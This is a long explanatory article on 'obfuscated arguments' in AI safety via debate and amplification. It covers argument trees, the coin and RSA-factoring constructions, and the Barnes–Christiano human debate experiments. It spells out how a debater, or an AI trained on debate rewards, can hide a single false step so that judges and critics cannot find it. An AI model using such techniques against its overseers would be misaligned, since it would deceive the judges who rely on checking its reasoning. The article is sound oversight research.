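# Obfuscated arguments: a limit on checking AI reasoning step by step

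## Checking a long argument one step at a time

People who use AI systems for demanding work often have to act on conclusions that they cannot judge as a whole. For example, an official might ask a model to draft a law that runs to hundreds of pages, where a few phrases may decide who gains power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of AI oversight, describes a human case in which Robert Moses, who held no elected office, wrote New York State laws that gave him more power than the legislators who voted for them realised.

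The official can still judge many single statements about the draft, such as whether a section lets an agency borrow money without a vote. The AI system could therefore present the case for its draft as a series of steps, each small enough for a person to judge. The official could then check the steps and trust the conclusion if none is wrong.

Obfuscated arguments limit what that plan can achieve. An obfuscated argument is typically a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true and nobody, not even its author, can say which step is false. AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions before lay judges.

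### Argument trees

An argument tree consists of a claim supported by subclaims, each supported by further subclaims, down to claims that a person can judge directly, called leaves. The judge is a person, or a model standing in for one, who rules on individual claims and thereby decides the outcome.

The claim "we can spend the last week of March in Bali" might rest on three subclaims: the trip fits the budget, everyone has the week off, and the passports will arrive in time. The passport claim rests on two others, that the express service takes two weeks and that more than two weeks remain. Those two are leaves, because we can check the first with a phone call and the second by looking at the calendar.

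An aggregation rule specifies how the truth of a claim depends on the truth of its subclaims. For the holiday, the rule is "all must hold", since cheap flights don't help a traveller without a passport. A conjunctive argument is one whose conclusion is supported only if every step holds. Other rules tolerate some false subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that does social science research and has to justify a statistical assumption. If a reader would accept the assumption when most of the published papers in the area are correct and support it, the rule is a majority vote. If 66 of 99 papers pass, 16 of those could turn out to be wrong and there would still be a majority.

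A tree can have a false leaf, or its subclaims can all be true and still fail to support the claim above them. Barnes and Christiano count both as flaws. In the holiday example, the budget, dates and passports could all be in order and the trip could still fall through because nobody listed visas.

Trees also grow quickly with depth. If every claim rests on two subclaims, a tree with twenty levels below the top claim has 2^20 leaves, a little over a million. Following a single path from the top claim to one leaf takes only twenty choices, and most of the hope for checking large arguments has rested on following one such path instead of checking every leaf.

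### Recursive debate

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that can do things their supervisors cannot. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which calls it "amplified oversight", gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the contract, but a second AI system might point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person can judge quickly.

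In recursive debate, two AI debaters break a disputed claim into subclaims, pick one, and repeat until the judge can decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with code review. The first debater writes a large, complicated pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and the second reviews it for faults.

The reviewer first claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces through the function on that input, line by line, and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function (ready-made code that the program borrows), and claims that the library does not behave as the coder said. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the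 one documented.

The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, which takes a minute. The judge doesn't need to understand the pull request, which would take an expert hours to review.

By itself, one fact about a library is very little evidence about the rest of the code. It is stronger evidence if a capable critic chose the path that led to it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described one debater as having a tree in its head while the other goes down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable critic could go anywhere in the tree and still ended up at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to think that the tree had no flawed leaves. The judge could not choose the path, just as someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake does not know which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists do know, and the procedure is an attempt to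 use their knowledge.

For the same reason, Barnes warned, a single transcript should not convince anyone who doubts that the debaters were playing well. If the reviewer had missed a worse bug elsewhere in the pull request, the exchange about library versions would not have revealed it. Debate is primarily a training method. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards over many debates, and the hope is that the systems learn that honest answers win. After that, they can answer without a debate each time.

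### The hope of 2018 and its assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, made the proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their central claim was that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because that depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. But the novice can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score, and the result is evidence about the move.

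They backed the comparison with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. The theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that may do only short computations, where "short" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can settle the questions in the class called P. If one debater may hand the judge a piece of evidence to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP, where an answer may be hard to find but is easy to verify once somebody has found it. Add a second debater who may reply, and the range widens again. With n turns, the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

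∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that the first debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the second debater replies (x₁), the first debater has a further statement x₂, and so on, with the judge H ruling "yes" at the end. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, provided that both debaters play optimally.

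PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Theorists expect PSPACE to be far larger than P, but such comparisons are hard to prove. Even whether P and NP differ was still an open question when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reviewed it in December.

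Irving and colleagues illustrate how a weak judge can settle a hard question with the example of counting the prime numbers that have at most n binary digits. For n = 200 there are about 10^60 numbers, too many for any judge to go through. So the first debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the second debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half and gives new counts, Bob again names the part that is wrong, and after about 200 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether that last number is prime.

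*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) further reduces how much the judge must read. Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation of about a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read 23 bits: twenty for the location, one for the disputed result and two for its inputs. The paper shows that for any question debate can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

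All of these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. This assumption is easy to overlook in the prime-counting example because the judge has so little work to do. But to say which half is wrong, Bob needs to know how many primes that half really contains. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting them takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^30 for n = 200.

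The 2018 paper acknowledged this, calling its complexity results analogies and saying that its authors did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. It also reported a small experiment in which two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar, who had to commit to a false label in advance, took turns revealing six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. That is a large gain, but the honest debater could readily find a pixel that would expose a lie, because it saw the whole digit and could run 10,000 simulated continuations before each move.

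Barnes and Christiano write that they never took the assumption literally either. They hoped that trained models would have compact representations of a problem that let them navigate an argument far too long to write out for a human reader. The debaters would unpack only the few parts the judge needed to see. By 2020 they thought this too optimistic, since debaters with limited computing power can settle only a much smaller class of questions. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give another reason for doubt. They think an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computation, so even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones.

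### What an obfuscated argument is

Debaters with limited abilities can know that an argument is wrong without being able to name the step that is false. Knowing only that some step must be false is not enough in a recursive debate, because the critic has to choose which branch to pursue.

The code review went well because the reviewer knew which function to attack. Suppose instead that the reviewer has seen thousands of similar programs and is confident, correctly, that this one will eventually corrupt its data, but neither the reviewer nor the coder can work out which function is to blame. The reviewer picks a function more or less at random, the coder truthfully defends it, and the judge arrives at a leaf that is true. The judge cannot check the experience behind the reviewer's confidence, so the coder wins even though the program will corrupt its data.

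An obfuscated argument is one that the debaters know or suspect contains a false step, but neither its author nor its critic can feasibly locate that step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that expanding the whole debate would expose the argument as false, but the debaters lack the computing power to do so. Obfuscation differs from a model concealing its real reasoning, because the author of an obfuscated argument does not know where the flaw is.

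The definition has to cover suspicion of a flaw as well as knowledge of one, because a critic can make the same claim about a sound argument. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge has a long argument, a critic who insists that something in it is wrong but cannot say what, and an author who replies that every step checked so far was fine.

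## How an argument can hide one false step from everyone, including its author

An author can deliberately build such an argument without knowing which step is false. Barnes and Christiano show how to do this with an example from formal logic. It requires only a supply of statements that neither side can settle, each about as likely to be true as false.

### One false claim, four leaves

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, such as "this coin landed heads" for a coin still under a cup. The debater then asserts both A and "A implies F". If both are true, so is F.

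In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false, and true otherwise. Similarly, someone who promises "if the shop is open, I'll bring milk" hasn't broken the promise by coming home without milk when the shop was shut.

Because F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false. It is "A implies F" if the coin landed heads, and A if it landed tails. Neither debater has looked under the cup, so neither knows which assertion is false. The critic can object that the two can't both be true, but the only reason to think so is that F is false, which is what they are debating.

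A judge who could check one of the two assertions would have an even chance of picking the false one, so the debater splits them further. To support A, the debater takes a second coin, B, and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". To support "A implies F", the debater takes a third coin, C, and asserts "C implies (A implies F)" and "(C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)". In each pair, the two assertions together imply the claim they support.

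There are now four leaves. If A is true, both leaves under A are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. "A implies F" is false in this case, so one of the two leaves under it must be false, and C determines which. If C is true, "C implies (A implies F)" is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. If C is false, that leaf is true, and the longer one is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one.

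If A is false, the false leaf is on the other side of the tree, under A. "A implies F" and both leaves under it are true. B determines which leaf under A is false.

| How the coins landed | The one false leaf |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

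The four rows are equally likely, so each leaf has a probability of 1/4 of being the false one.

The clumsy form "(B implies A) implies A" keeps false leaves from multiplying. If the debater instead supported A with B and "B implies A", A could be true and B false, which would put a false leaf under a true claim. Over ten rounds of splitting, such accidents would make about a third of the leaves false, and a judge would find one after a few checks. When the debater supports A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A", both are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. An argument for a false claim therefore has a single false leaf, however many times the debater splits it.

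### Ten levels down

After ten rounds the tree has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, and one of them is false. The debater has used 1,023 coins. Each leaf, taken alone, is 99.9% likely to be true.

A judge who checks 50 leaves at random finds the false one with probability 50/1,024, or about 5%. If all 50 turn out to be true, the judge has learned very little. Someone who started at even odds between this argument and a sound one of the same size should now put the chance that it is sound at about 51%. (How the number of checks grows with the size of an argument is a separate matter, which comes later.)

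The argument resembles a proof that a raffle with 1,024 tickets has no winner. Ticket 1 won't win, ticket 2 won't win, and so on for every ticket. Each statement is 99.9% likely, but the conclusion is false. Everybody can see the error in the raffle proof because they know that some ticket has to win. In the coin argument, only a person who already knows that F is false can see that some leaf has to fail.

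Finding the false leaf requires looking under only ten of the 1,023 cups. The first coin shows which half of the tree contains the leaf, the second shows which quarter, and the tenth shows the leaf itself. The critic in the 2018 theory of debate had unlimited computing power, which amounts to being allowed to lift any cup. Without that power, the ten-step route still exists, but nobody can follow it.

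The coin example has a gap as a model of real debates. A judge who can check one of its leaves, by finding out how some coins landed, could just as well follow the coins to the flaw. The example therefore shows how an author can spread one error very thinly without knowing where it ended up, but not how leaves can be easy to check while the route to the false one stays hidden. Barnes and Christiano use prime numbers to show that.

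### Prime numbers and factors

A whole number above 1 is prime if nothing divides it except 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. A computer can show very quickly that a number is composite without finding anything that divides it. One method uses the theorem that if N is a prime other than 2, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.

The number 91 looks prime to most people. Dividing 2^12 by 91 leaves a remainder of 1, because 4,096 is 45 × 91 + 1. So 2^84, which is 2^12 multiplied by itself seven times over, also leaves 1, and 2^90 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. If 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1, so 91 is composite. The calculation shows this without identifying its factors, 7 and 13.

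Tests of this kind remain fast for numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is much harder, as far as is publicly known, and the encryption system RSA relies on this difference. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read messages encrypted with that key.

RSA-2048 is a published challenge number of this type, 2,048 binary digits (bits) long. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime. The debater picks some number X and asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none above X. The critic has run a quick test and knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but can't say which. A critic that could always tell would also be able to factor the number. It could split the range covered by the false assertion in two, identify a part that contains a factor, and repeat, finding the factor after about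 two thousand rounds.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same trick with many intervals instead of two. The debater divides the numbers up to RSA-2048 into intervals and claims that each one contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims can be false, because RSA-2048 has only two prime factors, and the critic can do no better than check the intervals one by one.

The leaves here are easy to check. If an interval contains a million numbers, a computer can try them all within seconds. But the result doesn't help the critic decide where to look next, and there are about 10^302 intervals of that size below the square root of RSA-2048. The debater never has to write them all out, because it only has to split whichever range the critic asks about.

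The debater also claims knowledge it doesn't have. In the formal model of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a debater may answer a subquestion with "I don't know", which would be the honest answer for each of these intervals. The dishonest debater instead answers "no factor" every time, and is nearly always right.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular argument to cause trouble in a real debate. The honest case for the opposite answer is a test result and a proof that the test works, which is very different from a list of intervals. An honest debater could explain to the judge that mistakes in such a proof are fairly easy to find but factors are not. The judge could then treat the critic's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, while giving no weight to a failure to find a factor. The judge could even refuse to hear arguments that rely on a search like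 this one.

Factoring is also unusual because there is almost no intermediate stage between making no progress and having the factor, a point raised in the discussion below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. In most tasks, more work gradually improves the answer, so a critic with a bigger budget than the author will usually win, and one can see whether the verdict flips when the budgets change.

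The post also explores a way for the critic to test whether the debater knows what it claims. The critic chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the debater about the intervals for the new number. If the copy confidently answers "no factor" for every interval, the critic can name one where that is false. But the copy might admit that it doesn't know, and the researchers had no workable way to define when two problems are similar enough for that admission to count against the original claim. They also found problems for which the critic cannot produce a similar instance with a known answer.

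### Where factoring stands in December 2026

The example works only while the critic can't factor the number. In August, a debater could have claimed that RSA-896, a smaller challenge number, was prime, and no critic relying on published work could have named the false interval. Now anyone can look it up, because *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, which Weis found on 19 September with Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 30 years.

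The next target is the 1,024-bit key, a size that standards bodies have already retired for new signatures. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that DeepMind's agents and a group of cryptographers had found a way to factor such keys with less computation. A Russian trade-press article, Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gives the computing time required. Factoring one key directly would take between 500,000 and a million years on a single processor core. The new method would start with a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, after which each further key would take about 30 times less. The method is only theoretical so far. DeepMind did not factor a 1,024-bit key, and 2,048-bit keys remain secure against this work.

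On 30 November, the German cybersecurity agency said it was examining a claim that RSA-2048 encryption had been broken (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected what was known by 4 December. The unconfirmed reports pointed more towards elliptic curves, which rest on different mathematics, than towards factoring, although the head of Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

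Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, so the example still stands, though it is somewhat less certain than it was in the summer. If factoring did become easy, the logic example would still work, because it doesn't depend on any problem in number theory. It requires only statements that neither side can settle, such as claims about coins under cups.

### The same pattern in ordinary language

Most arguments that people care about don't involve coins or primes. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for these, which relies mainly on a certain kind of subclaim. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer being defended is right, and have about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would bring up.

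Suppose a city official has to defend the claim that a new bus lane has made buses more punctual, when in fact it has made no difference. The official's first subclaim is that fewer buses ran late this winter than last. If the lane had worked, this would very likely be true. Since it didn't, the number of late buses went up or down by luck, and the subclaim has about an even chance of being true.

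The official also needs a second subclaim, that the lane caused the improvement. The first subclaim is false if lateness didn't fall, and the second is false if it fell by luck. The two subclaims are related in the same way as A and "A implies F".

Suppose that lateness did fall, and the judge asks about the cause. The official can split that claim with another even-odds subclaim, that lateness fell more on streets with the new lane than on streets without it. This too would probably be true if the lane had worked, and has even odds if it didn't. The official also claims that the other streets are a fair comparison. That claim might depend on how the two groups of streets compared in earlier years and on whether the roadside counters missed any buses. By this point the judge and the official are discussing whether a counter on one street was working in February, and it probably was.

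In the logic example, "B implies A" is a subclaim of this kind. It is certain to be true if A is true, and has even odds of being true if A is false.

The recipe fails if the judge can settle an early subclaim outright, because an even-odds subclaim is false half the time. If the city publishes reliable figures on late buses, for example, the judge can check the official's first step and has an even chance of finding it false. The author therefore needs subclaims that take further argument to settle, and some subjects offer more of these than others. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that spreading the error over many leaves is often difficult, and that a judge might be able to tell when it is. Barnes and Christiano thought they could spread the error this way for every physics question in their experiments.

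When the recipe works, the author's position improves with every round. Either the claim under discussion is true and the author can defend it honestly, or it is false and the rest of the argument can assume it. With enough false assumptions, almost any conclusion is easy to support.

### Why nobody has to intend it

An author can follow the recipe without knowing that the answer is wrong. It starts with an answer that has to be defended and "may or may not be true". An official who sincerely believed in the bus lane would also look for things that ought to be true if the lane worked, find that they seemed to be true, and build on them.

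Ordinary quality control can also produce an argument with a hidden false step, even when its author isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose an analyst drafts twenty arguments for a recommendation and throws away each one in which a colleague finds a hole. Sound arguments can survive this if the recommendation is right, but if it is wrong, every draft has a hole, and any that remain are ones whose holes the colleague couldn't find.

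Training an AI system on debates could have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the system earns a reward when the judge accepts its argument and loses it when a critic names a flaw. When the system's answer is wrong, only arguments whose flaws the critic can't locate earn the reward, so training will favour them. The system may never represent to itself that it is producing such arguments.

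Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human experiments, and conclude that it is probably an attractor in some settings, meaning a state that a process tends to settle into by itself. However, the people who used the tactic had the job of defending a wrong answer. The experiments therefore show that debaters can discover obfuscation without instruction, but not how often an author with no stake in the answer would produce an obfuscated argument.

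Mathematicians have published incorrect proofs that they plainly believed themselves. Barnes and Christiano mention that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. (The theorem is true, but Kempe hadn't proved it.) Kempe's proof shows that a careful author can miss a false step in his own argument, even where every step is supposed to be checkable. It doesn't quite fit the definition of an obfuscated argument, because hardly anyone suspected a flaw for eleven years.

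This limits how much a test for deception could help. Even if the 1,024-leaf argument's author were questioned with a perfect lie detector, it could truthfully say of any leaf, "I'm 99.9% sure of it". The lie detector would catch a deliberate obfuscator only when it was asked about the conclusion. An author who had come to believe the conclusion would pass that question too.

### Amplification

The problem also appears in amplification, a proposal for scalable oversight that, unlike debate, has no opponent. A model splits a hard question into subquestions and hands them to copies of itself, which may split them again. Each level then combines the answers it receives from the level below. In the full scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, the developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the stronger model.

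In a comment below Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes described an obfuscated argument in this setting as a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer.

The prime number example applies here too. Suppose somebody asks whether RSA-2048 is prime. One way to split the question is into the steps of a quick test, each of which is simple arithmetic. The copies can do all the steps, and their combined answer, that the number is composite, is right. Another way is to divide the possible factors into intervals and ask one copy about each interval. A copy has no time to search its interval for a factor, so its best guess is that there isn't one. Almost every copy is right, but the combined answer, that RSA-2048 is prime, is wrong.

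Each copy in that tree gave the answer most likely to be correct. None argued for a false conclusion, or even saw the conclusion. The mistake came from the choice of subquestions, and the model that chose them may have been unable to detect that they were bad.

Requiring copies to report their uncertainty would help a little. Near the top of the tree, where the question is whether the factor lies in the lower or upper part of the range, a well-calibrated copy would report even odds, which should worry the reader. Near the bottom, each copy has good reason to be almost certain. Developers who sample the leaves to check the system's performance would find confident answers that are nearly all correct.

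Barnes's comment is only a sketch and reports no experiment. Barnes claims that one can't always tell a tree with a bad split and a wrong answer from a tree with a good split and a right answer without unpacking the entire tree.

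## The debate experiments, and why judges could not tell sound arguments from flawed ones

The examples with coins and prime numbers show that an author can hide a flaw from everyone. The evidence that people can do this when arguing about an ordinary subject comes from debates that a group at OpenAI staged between people in 2019 and 2020. The group wanted to find out whether someone who doesn't understand a subject can get correct answers from experts who do. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the difficulty to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have little reason to be careful, or even right, and the same is true of an AI system rewarded for impressing human judges.

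### Physics questions and lay judges

In each debate, two people who understood a physics question argued about it before a judge who didn't. One had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong answer and could mislead the judge in any way the rules allowed. The judge knew that one of them was honest, but not which one.

Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems are short and need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the cube pushes aside its own weight in water and then melts into that much water. The researchers looked for questions that their debaters could answer reliably and that bright, attentive judges often got wrong. They avoided questions with a simple, decisive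 argument for the right answer. They also had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what the toy does but nobody on the team could explain why.

The first judges were online crowd workers, who read transcripts and tended to rush. The researchers then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers had been measuring whether debate beat a baseline, such as the judge's accuracy after reading a single explanation. They then replaced this with a much higher target, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

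Barnes and Christiano also began to screen the judges after finding that workers from the recruiting site Positly often judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and missed at least one question on a quiz of easy physics problems. The quiz ensured that the judges would find the much harder debate questions difficult. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for dishonest debaters who were good at physics and deception, to play against honest debaters the team had trained. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round.

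### Tricks that new rules could stop

Early debates failed because a dishonest debater could dodge questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a new question. The researchers replaced this free exchange with rounds. In each round, both debaters made two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection.

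Later rules made a debater give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was could do this several times and recover all the lost points on reaching it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would keep losing points because there was no mistake to find.

Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. In one example, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent doubted that the displacement increased, the debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, which does sit lower once the air has gone. If the opponent doubted that the water would spill, the debater used it to mean the ice and the air together. Each step was true under one of these meanings, but neither meaning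 made both steps true.

The group's remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the developers can save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the claim meant. The copy has no information about which step the opponent is disputing, so it can't choose a meaning that helps defend that step. Human debaters can't be copied, so the group devised substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

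A dishonest debater could also break a question down wrongly and then make only true claims about the pieces, which left the opponent with no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer was better, given everything the debaters had claimed in that round. The honest debater could make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the claims were misleading.

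All of these rules help the honest debater show the judge where the opponent's argument goes wrong, but they rely on the debater knowing where that is. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, the debater didn't know. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from each pipe, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one of the pipes, which should make the water from that pipe squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

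A judge might well have preferred the perpetual motion argument, which is short. But Barnes and colleagues didn't want verdicts to depend on a lay judge's overall impression of two large arguments. They doubted that this would work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. They wanted the debate to narrow to one small claim, and the honest debater couldn't say which one.

The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already described a related tactic, in which a dishonest debater makes plausible but misleading arguments that take a long time to disprove, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. These arguments can be rebutted, so a more patient judge would solve the problem. But in the debate about the pipes, Barnes had no rebuttal to give, however long the judge was willing to listen.

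One of the later rules let a critic who knew that two claims couldn't both be true, but not which was false, rate the first as 50% likely and the second as 0% likely if the first was true. Those ratings expressed exactly what the critic knew, but they gave the judge no reason to believe them.

### A flawed tree and a sound one

Barnes and Christiano then deliberately built flawed trees for the iceberg question, a question about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string. Each node in these trees is a question, at any level, with one answer from the honest debater and one from the dishonest debater. In one tree, the wrong answer "It speeds up" rests on two subquestions. The dishonest debater answers "yes" to both, and if both answers were right, "It speeds up" would be right too.

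The flaw lies somewhere further down the tree. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except to check every node. At the early branchings, it was never clear which half of the tree contained the mistake. A reader of the post noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the parts, as a person would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

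For comparison, the researchers wrote out parts of some honest trees, which had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. An honest tree for the iceberg question had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had been asked about node 9 of this tree, and would have needed to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

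The debaters hardly disagreed about the leaves of the honest trees. The widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. A critic who can't name a flaw has to divide the doubt among all the leaves, so the gap on each one is small. Someone who is sure that one of 25 leaves is false, but has no idea which, will rate each of them 96% likely to be true. A dishonest critic of a sound argument can give the same ratings as an honest critic of a flawed one.

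The judge has to choose between the probabilities that the two debaters give for a leaf. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident of a leaf to favour the honest debater, and thought this was probably an unreasonable demand. The threshold is so high because their scoring rule heavily penalises a debater who is almost certain and wrong. Suppose the honest debater rates a leaf at 99.9% and the dishonest one rates it at 96%, so the honest debater considers an error forty times less likely. With a logarithmic score, a judge has to be about 98.9% sure that the leaf is true before the honest debater's figure has the better expected score. The judges had qualified partly by getting an easy physics problem wrong, so this is a lot of confidence to expect from them.

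So the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, because every step they check in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step they check in the flawed one.

Barnes and Christiano also saw the tactic in debates without a formal structure, but its effect there was harder to judge because the dishonest debater had many other ways to confuse matters.

### Features that might expose a flawed argument

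If flawed arguments of this kind had a distinctive feature, judges could use it to reject them and keep the rest. Barnes and Christiano looked for such a feature, and so did several of their readers.

Judges could not rely on length to identify a flawed argument, because the sound argument about icebergs was long too. In many subjects, experts can keep an argument short by using concepts that a lay judge lacks, so a debater has to build the argument up from simpler claims. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step.

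The flawed trees were also conjunctive, so one false step anywhere could undermine the conclusion. The honest trees were fairly conjunctive too, though the debaters may have been partly responsible. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For the ice cube, a debater might give the argument about weight and also describe what happens when an ice cube melts in a full glass. A mistake in one would not affect the other. If honest debaters could usually argue like this, judges could reasonably distrust anyone who didn't.

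Another possible test is to compare the argument with how the debater came to believe the conclusion, but this may not distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Someone who builds an obfuscated argument starts with the answer and looks for steps to support it, and an honest expert may have to do much the same. A physicist might reach an answer quickly using tricks and intuitions. A judge who doesn't share those intuitions needs either a justification of them or a full argument without the shortcuts, and the physicist may never have thought through either one before the debate.

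One could also argue that the critic should have found any error. This works for the short proof behind a primality test, but the honest debater often can't make the same case to the judge for a long physics argument. The claim may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know it is true from experience with many similar problems, which doesn't help a judge who lacks that experience.

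In 2025, Barnes still hoped for a procedure that could tell two kinds of debate apart, but did not propose one. In the first kind, the argument follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding, so they would quickly see which branch contained a flaw. In the second, it doesn't, so they would have to search for the flaw.

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. After working through many physics problems, an expert may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The expert can't break that feeling down into steps for a judge to check, because it comes from patterns across many cases.

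Barnes gave Filan an example of such a feeling: in a debate about mechanics, an argument might look fishy to Barnes because energy arguments are generally simpler than mechanical ones. In a debate about quantum physics, Barnes would "have no idea what reasonable argument strategies are". The judges in the experiments were in that position for most of the questions they saw. A dishonest critic could also accuse a sound argument of being the suspicious kind, and these judges would have had trouble telling fair accusations from unfair ones.

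### Testing the author with planted problems

The critic could test the author with a planted problem, one whose solution the critic already knows, instead of looking for signs in the argument. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two primes and ask the author to factor the product. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds this test to the rules of a debate.

After seeing the argument, the critic can either name a false step, as before, or put a planted problem to a fresh copy of the author. If the copy gives a definite answer, the critic can continue the debate on the planted problem. Because the critic holds the solution, it will win if that answer is wrong. If the copy says "I don't know", the critic has to go back and name a false step in the original argument, which it couldn't do in the first place.

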